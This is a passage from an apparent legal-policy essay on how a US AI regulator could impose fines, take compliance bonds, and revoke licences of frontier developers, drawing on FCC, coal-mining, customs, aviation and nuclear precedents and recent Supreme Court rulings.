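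The second answer is convincing about formal decisions but less so about informal pressure. Blair Levin, a former FCC chief of staff quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Companies Might Consider Nonpayment After Supreme Court Upheld FCC Fine Powers* (2026), says the agency's chair could refuse to resolve a company's pending business until it agreed to pay. A frontier developer would be especially exposed to this pressure if it needed a new licence for every large training run. Copying section 504(c) into an AI statute would forbid the regulator to reject the next application because of an unpaid fine. It would do little to stop the regulator from delaying that application for months, so the statute would also need a deadline for licensing decisions.

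Justice Thomas, who dissented alone, agreed with the majority about how the procedure should work in future. He objected that AT&T and Verizon could not have known this in 2024. The FCC wrote in its orders that each company "IS LIABLE FOR A MONETARY FORFEITURE" and that payment "shall be made" within 30 days. It claimed at the time that it could impose such penalties without a jury, and when the companies paid, no carrier had ever received a jury trial in a section 504 case. Thomas would have let them start again with a correct understanding of the law.

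On the facts of 2024 he has the better argument, and the majority left open whether the orders had misled the carriers into paying. The carriers have since been trying to get their money back. Verizon's *Petition for Rehearing* (2026) asked the Court to return its case to the Second Circuit so that it could claim a refund there, as AT&T could in the Fifth. The Court refused in August, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court Denies Verizon Bid to Pursue Refund on FCC Fine* (2026). In September the FCC opposed AT&T's claim, as Neenan (2026) reported in *FCC Not Interested in $57 Million Refund for AT&T*, and defended a fine that its chairman had voted against as a commissioner. An AI regulator could avoid such litigation by stating on the front of each order that the company need not pay unless a court tells it to.

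### Three lawful designs

Congress could give an AI regulator the FCC's procedure for fines. A brief cited by the Congressional Research Service found at least eleven other statutes with similar procedures, though the law firm A&O Shearman's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Power To Fine Regulated Parties Without Jury Trial* (2026) calls the FCC's "somewhat unusual among federal agencies". The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, for example, can assess a penalty against a hydropower operator after an informal hearing, and must sue for a fresh trial if the operator has not paid within 60 days. This procedure would benefit an AI regulator because its own engineers would investigate first and publish findings, and many companies would probably settle at that point.

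The disadvantage is delay. The press exposed the location-data breaches in 2018, the orders came in 2024, and if the carriers had refused to pay, the Justice Department could have waited until 2029 to sue. Eleven years after a security failure, a frontier developer would have replaced the model involved many times.

Delay also makes the fine smaller in real terms because no interest accrues. At the 8% financing cost assumed in the earlier bond example, a $100 million fine paid after five years costs a developer about $68 million in today's money. If the developer thinks there is only a 60% chance that the Justice Department will sue and win, the expected cost falls to $41 million, plus legal fees and any damage to its reputation. Charging interest from the date of the order would be risky, since the absence of interest was one of the Court's reasons for treating the FCC's orders as non-binding.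 Raising the maximum fine would be a safer way to make up for the delay.

The procedure also gives the Justice Department the final decision about enforcement. The law firm Morgan Lewis expects this to matter most in contested cases involving large sums (*Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions*, 2026), which would include almost any serious fine against a frontier developer. The department has limited staff and its own priorities, and it answers to a president who may want to protect an AI company or to punish one. Some commentators quoted by the Congressional Research Service think the extra work for the department will be fairly small, but their estimate covers the whole government, and a single abandoned case would matter much more in an industry with only a handful of companies.

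In a second design, the agency issues no order. It investigates and then sues in a federal district court, where a jury is available from the start. This avoids the years that the FCC spent between its notices and its orders. It could also end the agency's dependence on the Justice Department, because Congress can authorise an agency to sue with its own lawyers. The agency would then have to pay for litigation against some of the richest companies in the world, including document disclosure, expert witnesses and appeals. A jury would also hear evidence about access logs or model evaluations without an earlier decision by specialists, though the agency's specialists could testify.

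In the third design, the agency starts an in-house case, and the company can either stay there or move the case to a federal court. After *Jarkesy*, some members of Congress introduced similar bills. A company that stays with the agency has arguably waived its right to a jury, and it gets a quicker and cheaper decision with less publicity. A developer might prefer the agency if a public trial would reveal how it protects its weights.

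The legal support for this third design is less direct. The Congressional Research Service says *AT&T* "may arguably support" it, because the Court accepted a scheme in which companies chose between two kinds of review. But the FCC's order was not binding when the carriers chose, whereas an in-house decision under this design would bind the company that opted for it. The company's waiver of a jury would have to be clearly voluntary. If the regulator offered a 90% discount on fines to companies that stayed in-house, a court might well find the choice coerced.

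Direct suit seems the best of the three for large, disputed fines against frontier developers. The FCC's procedure works well when an agency has thousands of licensees and most of them will pay a modest fine to end the matter. But a frontier developer facing a $100 million fine has good reason to wait to be sued, now that the Court has confirmed that it can. For smaller breaches such as a late report, where neither side wants a trial, a non-binding order would probably be enough.

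Most of these problems don't arise when the agency revokes a licence instead of imposing a fine. Lawyers at the firm HWG, also quoted by Broadband Breakfast, noted that the ruling didn't affect the FCC's power to modify or revoke licences. If a regulator finds revocation quicker than fining, it may be tempted to threaten a company's licence over a breach that deserves only a fine.

### Penalties in state AI laws

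California and New York both require the state to sue for fines in court. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The penalty applies when a large developer fails to publish a required document, doesn't report a safety incident, makes certain false statements about risk or breaks its own published safety framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and a court decides.

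New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows the Attorney General to seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's 2025 version set the limits at $10 million and $30 million, but the governor negotiated them down before signing it.

*Jarkesy* did not require the states to seek these fines in court. The Supreme Court has not applied the Seventh Amendment to the states, so a state can let an agency impose fines if its own constitution permits this. A suit in state court does not guarantee a jury. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that a judge alone tries civil-penalty cases under the state's unfair competition law. It is unclear whether a court would treat SB 53 the same way.

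The 2024 federal bill would have been harder to defend. If the new Commerce Department office could have collected its daily fines itself, the arrangement would have closely resembled the one in *Jarkesy*, and the government would have had to rely on the public-rights exception.

### How large a fine can be

The Eighth Amendment forbids "excessive fines". In the leading case, *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without declaring it. Carrying the money was legal, and he meant to use it to repay a lawful debt, but federal law required him to report any amount over $10,000. The government sought forfeiture of all of it. The Supreme Court ruled against the government by 5 to 4, holding that a punitive forfeiture is unconstitutional if it is "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offence. Bajakajian's offence was a failure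 to report, which had caused little harm and carried a maximum fine of $5,000 under the sentencing guidelines.

"Grossly" leaves legislatures a lot of room, and the Court said that judging the gravity of an offence is mainly their job. For a security failure, the hard question would be whether to count actual or potential harm. If nobody can show that the contractor copied the weights, the developer will say that its breach was a paperwork offence like Bajakajian's. The regulator will reply that the rule exists because a single theft could be catastrophic and irreversible. The regulator has the stronger case if the legislature put that reason in the statute and graded the penalties accordingly, because a court could then rely on the legislature's judgment of the danger and not just the agency's.

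The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Excessive Fines Clause protects corporations, and expressly left the question open in *Browning-Ferris Industries v. Kelco Disposal* (1989). Colorado's highest court held in 2019 that it does, in a case about an $841,200 state fine against Dami Hospitality for going without workers' compensation insurance. But the court also said that judges should compare each day's fine with each day's offence, rather than look only at the total. Under that approach, a fine of $1 million a day might survive even after a year, when the total would be $365 million.

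If the clause turns out not to cover companies, a developer can still argue that a fine violates due process. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), the Supreme Court accepted that a wildly disproportionate penalty can do so, and it applied that test to a corporation. The railway had overcharged two passengers by 66 cents each and had to pay each of them $75, more than a hundred times as much. The Court still upheld the penalty because the state had an interest in making railways obey the rules on fares.

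Neither limit is likely to constrain fines in California or New York. SB 53 defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty of $1 million for a single violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer that expected to gain more than that by skipping a safety step could still expect to profit after paying the fine.

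## Compliance bonds: how they are posted, taken and contested

A regulator that follows the FCC's procedure may wait years for a fine, whereas a compliance bond secures the money in advance. A surface coal mining bond pays for restoring the land if the operator fails to do it, while a customs bond commits an importer to pay agreed sums for breaking import rules.

### The judgment-proof problem

Economists call a company "judgment-proof" if it could cause more harm than it could pay for. Steven Shavell explained in the 1980s that such a company takes too little care because it ignores any loss beyond the value of its assets.

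Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets could spend $30 million on a security measure that cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The measure would save the public an expected $50 million, more than it costs. But the developer can lose at most $2 billion, so its own expected saving is only $10 million and it has no financial reason to buy the measure.

A $100 million bond changes the developer's calculation if the regulator can take it whenever the developer skips the measure, whether or not a disaster follows. With a 50% chance of getting caught, the developer's expected cost of skipping the measure is $50 million. A $100 million fine would work equally well if the state could collect it as reliably. But under the earlier assumptions about delay and the Justice Department, such a fine costs the developer only about $41 million, or about $20 million after accounting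 for the chance of getting caught, so the developer would skip the measure and risk the fine. The bond loses some of this advantage if the developer can also delay the draw for years.

A cash bond comes out of the company's own assets, so it doesn't increase the total the company can lose, but it does stop the owners from spending the money or paying it to themselves before any forfeiture. A surety bond adds someone else's money, and it gives the surety a reason to check the company's conduct before selling the guarantee and while it lasts.

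Bonds are also expensive, especially for small companies relative to their revenue. A developer that locks up $100 million in cash bears the $8 million annual financing cost assumed earlier, less any interest the account earns. A surety might charge a rich and established company $1 million a year for the same guarantee, but it would probably ask a new company for cash collateral, which would save that company very little. A $100 million bond equals 20% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million, and 0.2% for one that brings in $50 billion. If every developer had to post the same amount, some might leave the market without breaking any rule.

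### Choosing the instrument

The form of a bond determines where the money is while the two sides argue, and often who has to go to court.

| Instrument | Where the money is during a dispute | Who usually has to sue |
|---|---|---|
| Cash lodged with the regulator | With the regulator | The licensee, to get it back |
| Cash in escrow | With a neutral holder | Depends on the terms for releasing it |
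| Letter of credit | With the regulator, once it has drawn | The licensee, to get it back |
| Surety bond | With the surety | The regulator, if the surety refuses to pay |
| Self-bond | With the licensee | The regulator |

A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay when the regulator presents certain documents. The bank checks the documents, not whether the licensee broke a rule, and courts normally stop payment only in narrow circumstances such as fraud. A surety owes payment only if the licensee defaults, so it can investigate and argue that no breach occurred or that the bond doesn't cover the breach. If the surety pays, it normally tries to recover the money from the licensee.

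The federal mining rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations*, set minimum standards for state and federal regulators and allow all of these except a neutral escrow. An operator can also pledge land, government bonds or highly rated securities. The regulator must discount that collateral for the cost of selling it and the risk that it will lose value. Customs also accepts cash or US government obligations in place of a surety, under the bond rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012).

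With a self-bond, an operator promises to pay from its own resources, so it doesn't have to set aside assets or pay a surety. To qualify, it must have been in business for five years and pass a financial test, such as having an A credit rating. Its self-bonds may not exceed 25% of its tangible net worth in the United States, which excludes assets such as goodwill and patent rights. A frontier developer whose value lay mostly in its models and code might therefore qualify for only a small self-bond. A more basic weakness is that a self-bond is worth least when the company is failing, which is when the regulator is most likely to need it. An operator that no longer meets the test has 90 days to provide another form of bond, but by then it may not find anyone willing to guarantee it.

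If the bank or surety behind a coal operator's bond fails, the regulator must give the operator up to 90 days to find a replacement. An operator that hasn't found one by then must stop extracting coal. A similar condition in an AI licence could halt a training run because the developer's bank or surety had failed, even though the developer had done nothing wrong. A legislature would need to decide in advance whether it wanted that result.

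### Coal mining

A coal operator cannot get its permit, or disturb any land, until the regulator has accepted its bond. The operator submits an estimate of what restoring the land will cost, but the regulator sets the amount, taking account of the terrain, the geology, the water and how easily plants will grow back. The bond must cover the full cost of the regulator restoring the land itself if the operator abandons the work, and must be at least $10,000 for each permit. If the area grows or the expected cost changes, the regulator adjusts the amount after notifying the operator and offering an informal conference. An operator can also post a bond for one section of a mine at a time, so it doesn't have to secure the whole mine at once.

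The operator gets its money back in stages. The regulator may release 60% once the operator has filled and regraded the land, and some of the rest once vegetation has returned. It keeps enough to pay somebody else to replant if the vegetation dies, and releases this only after a further period of responsibility, which can last five or ten years. Neighbours with interests at stake may object to a release and ask for a public hearing.

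Under section 800.50, the regulator must begin forfeiture of the bond if the operator won't or can't correct a violation, fails to meet the terms of its permit, or defaults on the conditions of the bond. It sends the operator and the surety a notice by certified mail stating the reasons, the amount and the conditions for avoiding forfeiture. It bases the amount on the estimated cost of the reclamation plan, not on how badly the operator behaved. The operator can avoid forfeiture by agreeing to a schedule for the work and showing that it can carry it out. The regulator may also let the surety do the work instead of paying.

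*Bond Forfeiture* (1987), a directive from the Interior Department's Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement (OSMRE), describes the forfeiture procedure for mines that the federal government regulates directly. It calls forfeiture "the ultimate means to obtain reclamation". Officials could begin forfeiture 30 days after an operator ignored an order to stop work and fix a violation, or as soon as the operator filed for bankruptcy. An inspector sent a request to a senior official, who had to consider how serious the violation was and whether another sanction would work better.

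The directive gave an operator 30 days from the notice to respond by correcting the violation, asking for an informal conference or appealing to the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals. A request for a conference put the forfeiture on hold while a survey team worked out what repairs the site needed and what they would cost. If the two sides reached a written agreement and the operator kept to it, OSMRE withdrew the notice. Otherwise, OSMRE sent the surety a letter demanding payment. If the surety refused, OSMRE passed the case to government lawyers to start collection proceedings.

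State procedures vary. The Illinois Administrative Code gives the operator a right to a hearing at least 30 days after it receives the notice.

Section 800.50 lets the regulator collect only if the operator has done nothing to avoid forfeiture, has missed the deadline to appeal, or has lost its appeal. A mining letter of credit is payable as soon as the bank receives the notice of forfeiture, but the regulator still has to wait for any appeal to end. The Bureau of Land Management, another part of the Interior Department, is stricter with the mining it regulates on federal land. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *What if the amount forfeited will not cover the cost of reclamation?* (2013), an appeal doesn't delay collection unless the appeals board grants a stay. The wording of the appeal rule can therefore affect when the regulator collects as much as the choice between a bank and a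 surety does.

Once it has the money, the regulator must spend it on the land the bond covers. If the work costs less than expected, the regulator returns the difference to whoever paid. If it costs more, the operator owes the rest.

### What happens to the mining permit

An operator can forfeit its bond over a single unrepaired slope, but forfeiture does not revoke its permit. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Suspension or revocation of permits* sets out a separate procedure for revocation, which usually requires a worse record. The Director of OSMRE must first find a pattern of violations that the operator committed wilfully or through an "unwarranted failure to comply". The Director then orders the operator to show cause why it should keep its permit. If the operator answers and asks for a hearing, the Office of Hearings and Appeals must hold one in public, with 30 days' notice, and give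 a written decision within 60 days afterwards.

Under the revocation rule, violations by contractors and anyone else mining on the operator's behalf also count against the operator, unless it proves "deliberate sabotage". Under such a rule, an AI developer could not escape responsibility by blaming a contractor who had access to its weights, but it might by showing that the contractor was a spy.

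The operator must finish restoring the land even after revocation. The OSMRE directive lists failure to do so on time as a ground for taking the bond, so forfeiture can come before or after revocation.

The law connects the two sanctions more closely when an operator applies for its next permit. The U.S. Code's *Permit approval or denial* bars a regulator from issuing a permit while any mine the applicant owns or controls is in violation, unless the applicant proves that it has corrected the problem or is correcting it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Providing violation information* also requires an applicant to disclose any bond it forfeited in the previous five years.

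But an operator that has forfeited a bond can regain its eligibility by repairing the damage. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) counts a notice of forfeiture as a violation only if the underlying problem remains uncorrected, or if the bond fell short and the operator has not obeyed an order to pay the difference. For Indian lands, the Code's *Basis for denial of a permit or lease* lets officials reject an applicant because of a forfeiture unless someone has since restored the land at no cost to the landowner or the government.

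Applicants also have some procedural protections at this stage. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Permit eligibility determination* requires the regulator to send written reasons and explain how to appeal. The Code of Federal Regulations also allows an operator challenging a violation in good faith to receive a provisional permit in the meantime, unless a court has already upheld the violation. The statute requires an opportunity for a hearing before an operator is permanently barred for a pattern of wilful violations and irreparable damage.

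The provisional permit may be the most useful of these rules for AI. Without it, a developer could win its dispute over a bond and still lose a year of training because the regulator refused its next licence while the dispute was pending.

### Customs

Customs often lets goods into the country before it has finished checking them. In return, the importer signs a bond, usually backed by a surety, promising among other things to pay the duties, supply missing documents and hand the goods back if customs finds they don't qualify for entry.

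The bond sets in advance the sum owed for each default, which lawyers call liquidated damages. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Basic importation and entry bond conditions*, an importer that doesn't return goods on demand owes their full value, or three times their value if they are alcoholic drinks, restricted or prohibited. An importer that doesn't pay its estimated duties on time owes twice the unpaid amount or $1,000, whichever is greater. Failing to file required security information about a cargo costs $5,000 per violation. The government doesn't have to prove how much harm the default caused, and the importer agrees that customs itself will determine the value of the goods.

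*Claims for Liquidated Damages; Penalties Secured by Bonds*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the procedure. If an importer fails to return restricted goods worth $200,000, customs sends it a written demand for $600,000 and simultaneously notifies the surety. The importer has 60 days to petition for relief, and can either deny the default or explain why it deserves leniency. The petition needs no particular form, and a customs officer decides it.

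The officer can cancel the claim or reduce it, say to $150,000. If the importer pays that amount within 60 days, the matter normally ends there. The importer can also file a supplemental petition, whether or not it has paid. If the same officer refuses further relief, a headquarters official reviews the case. If the importer neither pays nor petitions again, the full $600,000 becomes due.

If the importer files no petition, or ignores the decision on one, customs turns to the surety for payment. The surety then has 60 days to file its own petition. If nobody pays, the case goes to the Justice Department, and customs will no longer consider a petition. Customs can also threaten to stop accepting bonds from a surety that falls behind, which may be worse than the debt for a company that sells bonds to importers.

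This arrangement is quick because it encourages settlement. An importer that disputes a $600,000 claim may prefer to pay $150,000, even if it thinks it did nothing wrong. That may be a reasonable way to save everyone effort when there are thousands of minor claims. But if it were applied to a handful of frontier developers and very large sums, one officer would have a great deal of discretion, and other developers would learn from each decision how much they could get away with.

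### Repair, punishment and shortfalls

Under the mining bond, the regulator can claim the estimated cost of a known repair task, but must spend the money on that task and return what is left. Under the customs bond, a claim for double the unpaid duty may cover the duty and the cost of collecting it, but a claim for three times the value of prohibited goods is hard to explain as compensation. The larger claim deters importers, and to that extent it works like a fine they agreed to in advance.

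Mining law keeps penalties separate from the bond. The *Penalties* section of the U.S. Code allows a civil penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, and each day can count as a separate violation. The amount depends on the seriousness of the violation and the operator's history, negligence and good faith in correcting the problem. None of these factors affects the size of a bond draw. An operator can owe both the cost of the repair and the penalty.

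How well either bond works depends on whether it is large enough. Congress and the regulators expected some mining bonds to fall short, since the rules make the operator liable for the difference. The OSMRE directive let officials adopt a different reclamation plan when the forfeited money would not pay for the approved one, so the land might be left in a worse state than the operator had promised. These provisions do not show how common shortfalls are.

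The way a bond's amount is set suggests how it could be wrong. The regulator starts with the operator's estimate, and the operator saves money if that estimate is low. The work may also take place decades later, at different prices. If the bond falls short, a right to collect the difference is worth little against a bankrupt operator, and bankruptcy is often why the regulator needed the bond. Customs officers can reduce or cancel a claim, so the sum that customs demands is a poor guide to what it collects. An AI regulator should publish what it demands and what it collects, along with the actual cost of any repair, because otherwise nobody will be able to tell whether its bonds are working.

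### Whether a bond draw needs a jury

Neither *Jarkesy* nor *AT&T* was about a bond, so applying them to one is inference. In *AT&T*, the FCC's orders were lawful largely because the agency could not collect without suing in a court where the company could have a jury. A regulator that already holds a developer's cash can take it without suing, and the developer has to sue to get it back. The developer would have no constitutional right to a jury in that suit, because the Supreme Court said in *Lehman v. Nakshian* (1981) that the Seventh Amendment does not apply to suits against the federal government. In that respect, taking cash looks more like the unlawful SEC fine, which the agency could have collected from Jarkesy's wages.

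A letter of credit has the same effect once the bank has paid. A surety bond is closer to the FCC's procedure, because if the surety refuses to pay, the government must sue, and the surety can deny in court that any breach took place. The choice of instrument could therefore determine whether a jury hears the dispute.

Whether a draw on the bond requires a jury also depends on its purpose. The penalty in *Jarkesy* was a legal remedy because it was punitive. If a draw pays only for repair and any surplus goes back to the developer, the regulator would have a good argument that no jury is needed, because the draw restores things to how they should have been. The argument isn't conclusive, because a bond is also a contract, and the old courts of law used juries to hear claims for money owed under contracts. A fixed $50 million draw for a security failure, unrelated to any cost, would be much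 harder to defend and might also count as a fine under the Excessive Fines Clause.

Mining law includes a punitive sanction for which the state holds the money during the dispute. To contest a mining penalty, a person must send the proposed amount to the Interior Department within 30 days, and the department holds it in escrow. Anyone who fails to pay loses "all legal rights to contest" the violation or the amount. Those who pay can have a public hearing within the department, and if they win, they get the money back with at least 6% interest.

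Congress wrote the mining rule in 1977, long before *Jarkesy*. The government could now defend it by comparing mining standards to the workplace-safety rules in *Atlas Roofing*. An AI regulator that copied the rule for a $100 million penalty would take a serious risk. The mining rule requires payment before any hearing, whereas nobody had to pay an FCC order before a trial.

The regulator might answer that the developer consented when it signed the bond. People can waive a civil jury, and in *D. H. Overmyer Co. v. Frick Co.* (1972) the Supreme Court enforced a broader waiver. A company had fallen behind on payments for a refrigeration system and signed a note allowing its creditor to get a court judgment without notice or a hearing. The Court upheld the clause because the company had lawyers, knew what it was signing and received better payment terms in return. Mining self-bonds can include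 a similar term, under which the agreement "shall operate as a judgment" against the company after forfeiture where state law permits.

Frontier developers also have excellent lawyers, and a licence is worth far more than easier payment terms. But Overmyer could have refused the note and argued with its creditor in the ordinary way, whereas a developer that refuses to sign the bond can't lawfully train a model. The Court warned in *Overmyer* that the result might differ where one side had much greater bargaining power or gave nothing in return. A government that writes the form and controls entry to the industry has much greater bargaining power than the developer.

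A court would probably enforce a clear waiver for modest fixed sums, such as a charge for each late report, especially if the developer could choose between the agency and a court when the dispute arose. A court seems much less likely to enforce a general waiver in the small print of a compulsory bond. Congress could avoid the question by separating repair costs from penalties. The regulator could draw repair costs from the bond after notice and a written reply, while a neutral escrow holder kept any punitive amount until the developer agreed to pay or a court decided the case with a jury available.

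### What an AI bond could secure

A bond works best when a regulator can tell whether the licensee has done a required task and can pay someone else to do it if not. An independent audit meets both conditions. If a developer fails to commission one, the regulator can draw on the bond to hire an auditor, though the developer would still have to give the auditor access. Bonds also suit custody of the weights after a bankruptcy, the closest AI equivalent to an abandoned mine. Someone has to keep the servers secure, or delete the weights and prove it, when the company may not be paying its staff. A regulator could get quotes for that work before issuing a licence.

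A fixed charge per violation, like the one for customs filings, would suit incident reports better, because only the developer knows what happened and spending money can't fix a missed deadline. The charge would have to be much larger than $5,000 for a frontier developer to notice, but raising it would also make it look more like a fine.

The security of model weights falls between these cases. In the example of the contractor's account, the regulator could issue a mining-style notice requiring the developer to hire independent investigators within 30 days or lose $4 million of its bond, which the regulator would then spend on hiring them itself. The investigation would help to settle whether the inspector misread the logs. Any money left over would go back to whoever had paid it. Under a customs-style bond, the developer might instead owe $20 million for each month of unauthorised access,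 or $60 million for the three months. That would give it a stronger reason to check its accounts, but whether it owed anything would depend on the disputed question of whether the access was unauthorised.

Neither kind of bond could repair the damage if the contractor had copied the weights. A mining regulator can hire a firm to regrade a hillside, but no firm can retrieve a file from everyone who has it. The AI regulator could still pay for an investigation and for better security in future.

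The size of the possible harm is another obstacle. To cover a $10 billion disaster in full, a developer would have to lock up $10 billion in cash or find a surety willing to risk that much on a danger nobody can price with confidence. Mining law covers injuries and property damage through separate liability insurance instead of bonds, and requires operators to carry at least $300,000 of bodily injury cover per occurrence. Insurers can write these policies because they have long experience of mining accidents, but they have no comparable record for AI catastrophes.

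Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, describes an "extreme judgment-proof problem", in which few parties, if any, could be held to account after the event. He points out that governments already bear much of the risk, because they can't credibly promise not to help the victims of a major disaster. For existential risks, governments would be judgment-proof too.

Trout proposes that developers above a computing threshold pay the government a fee for each training run, based on the run's estimated risk. A panel of experts, including the developers, would estimate the risk, and a scoring system would reward honest answers. In return, the government would act as insurer of last resort. Trout acknowledges that the scoring method needs more testing. He criticises the older US scheme for nuclear power stations, which charged each plant a fixed rate on its maximum output and so gave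 operators no reward for running it more carefully. The same criticism would apply to an AI bond whose size depended only on the computing power used in training.

A developer would pay Trout's fee without having broken any rule, so the government would have no breach to prove and disputes would be about the risk estimate. A developer that thought the panel had overstated the danger of its next model would want to see the panel's reasoning and reply to it before paying, but Trout's proposal includes no procedure for that.

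## Revoking a licence: the ordinary procedure in other industries

A developer that loses its licence has to stop work, unlike one that is fined or has its bond drawn on, so it has more reason to want a hearing first. Federal agencies in older industries nearly always offer a hearing before revoking a licence, although a few give a company little more procedure than they would before fining it.

### The default rule in section 558(c)

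The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), passed in 1946, governs how US federal agencies make decisions. Under section 558(c), an agency may begin proceedings to suspend or revoke a federal licence only after giving the licensee written notice of "the facts or conduct which may warrant the action" and an opportunity to "demonstrate or achieve compliance".

The developer whose contractor had access to its weights could use that opportunity to demonstrate compliance, by proving that the inspector misread the logs, or to achieve it, by closing the account and tightening its controls. Closing the account wouldn't undo a theft, though, so the agency might still say that the breach couldn't be repaired.

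Congress couldn't avoid section 558(c) just by calling an AI licence something else. The APA's definition of a licence includes a registration, an approval, a charter, a membership or any "other form of permission". A later statute can override the section only if it does so expressly.

The section doesn't require notice and a chance to comply if the breach was wilful, or if "public health, interest, or safety" requires otherwise. Courts have disagreed about what counts as wilful. In *Goodman v. Benson* (1961), the Seventh Circuit included "careless disregard" of legal requirements. In *Capitol Packing Co. v. United States* (1965), the Tenth Circuit required an intentional misdeed, or neglect so gross that it amounted to one. A developer that forgot to close a contractor's account might get a chance to comply under the Tenth Circuit's test but not under the Seventh's.

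The public-interest exception could be wider still, since a regulator might claim that any breach by a frontier developer affects public safety. One modest check is to make the agency state its grounds for using an exception at the start. For explosives licences, the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives has a rule called *Opportunity for compliance*. Officials who want to skip the usual opportunity to comply must allege wilfulness or a public-interest reason in the notice. Otherwise the licensee gets 15 days to respond with facts, arguments or a proposed settlement.

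Section 558(c) also protects a licensee that applies for renewal on time. If the licensed activity is a continuing one, the old licence stays in force until the agency decides the application. Mark and Scher recommended licences that lapse unless renewed. Under such a scheme, this rule would stop an agency from shutting a developer down merely by delaying its decision, though the agency could still refuse the renewal.

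### When the agency must hold a trial-type hearing

A right to notice and a chance to comply does not include a right to a hearing. The APA requires a trial-type hearing only where another statute requires the agency to decide "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing". The agency's leaders or an administrative law judge preside. Each side presents evidence and may cross-examine witnesses as far as needed for a full account of the facts. Officials who investigated the case may not help to decide it, and the decision must rest on the hearing record.

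If a licensing statute says only "after a hearing", it is less certain what kind of hearing the agency must hold. Some appeals courts used to accept an agency's reasonable view of what its statute required. The Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so courts must now interpret each statute themselves. Congress could spare an AI regulator years of litigation by including the words "on the record". If Congress required no hearing, the APA would add little to section 558(c), and the developer would have to rely on the *Mathews* factors.

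In a trial-type hearing, the side asking for the order, which in a revocation case is the agency, has the burden of proof. The Supreme Court explained in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) that this is a burden of persuasion, so the agency loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. An AI regulator might prove that the contractor's account had access for three months but fail to prove that anyone copied the weights.

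The usual standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the allegation is more likely true than not. The Supreme Court settled this in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981). The SEC had found that Charles Steadman, who managed several mutual funds, had broken the securities laws, and it permanently barred him from working with any investment adviser. He argued that such a severe sanction, based partly on inferences about his intentions, required "clear and convincing" evidence. The Court held 7 to 2 that Congress had chosen the lower standard in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA).

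Some state courts give more protection to people whose careers depend on a licence. In *Nguyen v. Department of Health* (2001), Washington's highest court held that the state needed clear and convincing evidence to revoke a doctor's licence.

A rough formula shows what is at stake in the choice. Suppose that wrongly revoking a licence costs society W, and wrongly leaving it in place costs M. Revocation is then worthwhile if the probability that the charge is true exceeds

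W / (W + M).

If wrongly revoking a licence is as bad as leaving a careless developer in charge of dangerous weights, the threshold for revocation is a 50% probability that the charges are true, which matches the preponderance standard. If wrongful revocation is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 75%. If leaving the developer in charge is nine times as bad, it falls to 10%, and the agency would be revoking licences over charges that were probably false.

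No court would accept a 10% standard of proof, but a legislature can still allow for catastrophic risk. It can require the agency to prove the breach on a preponderance of the evidence, and let it then consider how dangerous the breach was when choosing the sanction.

### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies pilots, airlines, aircraft designs and factories. Under section 44709 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, it may revoke "any part of a certificate" if it decides after an investigation that safety and the public interest require this. It must first tell the holder its reasons and, except in an emergency, give the holder a chance to answer.

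The holder can then appeal to a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). NTSB's *How to file an Appeal* gives the ordinary deadline as 20 days from service of the order. Filing an appeal automatically puts the revocation on hold. The Board isn't bound by the FAA's findings of fact, and it may replace a revocation with a civil penalty. Until Congress removed the requirement in 2012, the Board had to follow the FAA's published guidance on sanctions and the FAA's reasonable interpretations of its own rules. A similar board for AI could decide for itself what "adequate security" meant, rather than follow the interpretation of the regulator that wrote the phrase.

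The statute gives the Board 60 days to decide. Either side can then go to court, though the FAA may do so only if it thinks the decision will significantly harm its work. The court must accept the Board's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

A company that the FAA fines usually gets a less independent decision. Under section 46301, an administrative law judge in the Transportation Department hears the smaller cases, and the company's first appeal goes to the FAA itself. Only pilots, flight engineers, mechanics and repairmen can take a fine to the NTSB. For penalties above a statutory ceiling, the FAA has to sue in federal district court, where either side can demand a jury. In-house fines have looked legally vulnerable since *Jarkesy*, but the revocation procedure, in which a second agency reviews the facts afresh, has no obvious weakness of that kind.

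### Nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handles fines and revocations in much the same way. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedure for Imposing Requirements by Order* sets out both procedures.

Before doing either, the NRC can send a "demand for information" that states the suspected violation or hazard. The licensee must answer under oath, normally within 20 days, and admit or deny each allegation. This would be a sensible first step for the case of the contractor's account, because the regulator would get a sworn explanation of the logs before deciding what to accuse the developer of.

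To revoke a licence, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues an order that states the charges and the proposed action. The licensee has 20 days to answer under oath and may demand a hearing. The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) explains that a licensee can ordinarily contest an order before it takes effect. The NRC can shorten this process in urgent cases.

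To impose a fine, the NRC first sends a notice stating the proposed amount. The company has 20 days to pay or to answer, and may deny the violation or plead extenuating circumstances. An official considers the answer and issues an order, after which the company has another 20 days to request a hearing. The procedure for fines therefore includes a written exchange before the agency issues an order, whereas a reactor owner facing revocation has to rely on section 558(c) for such an exchange.

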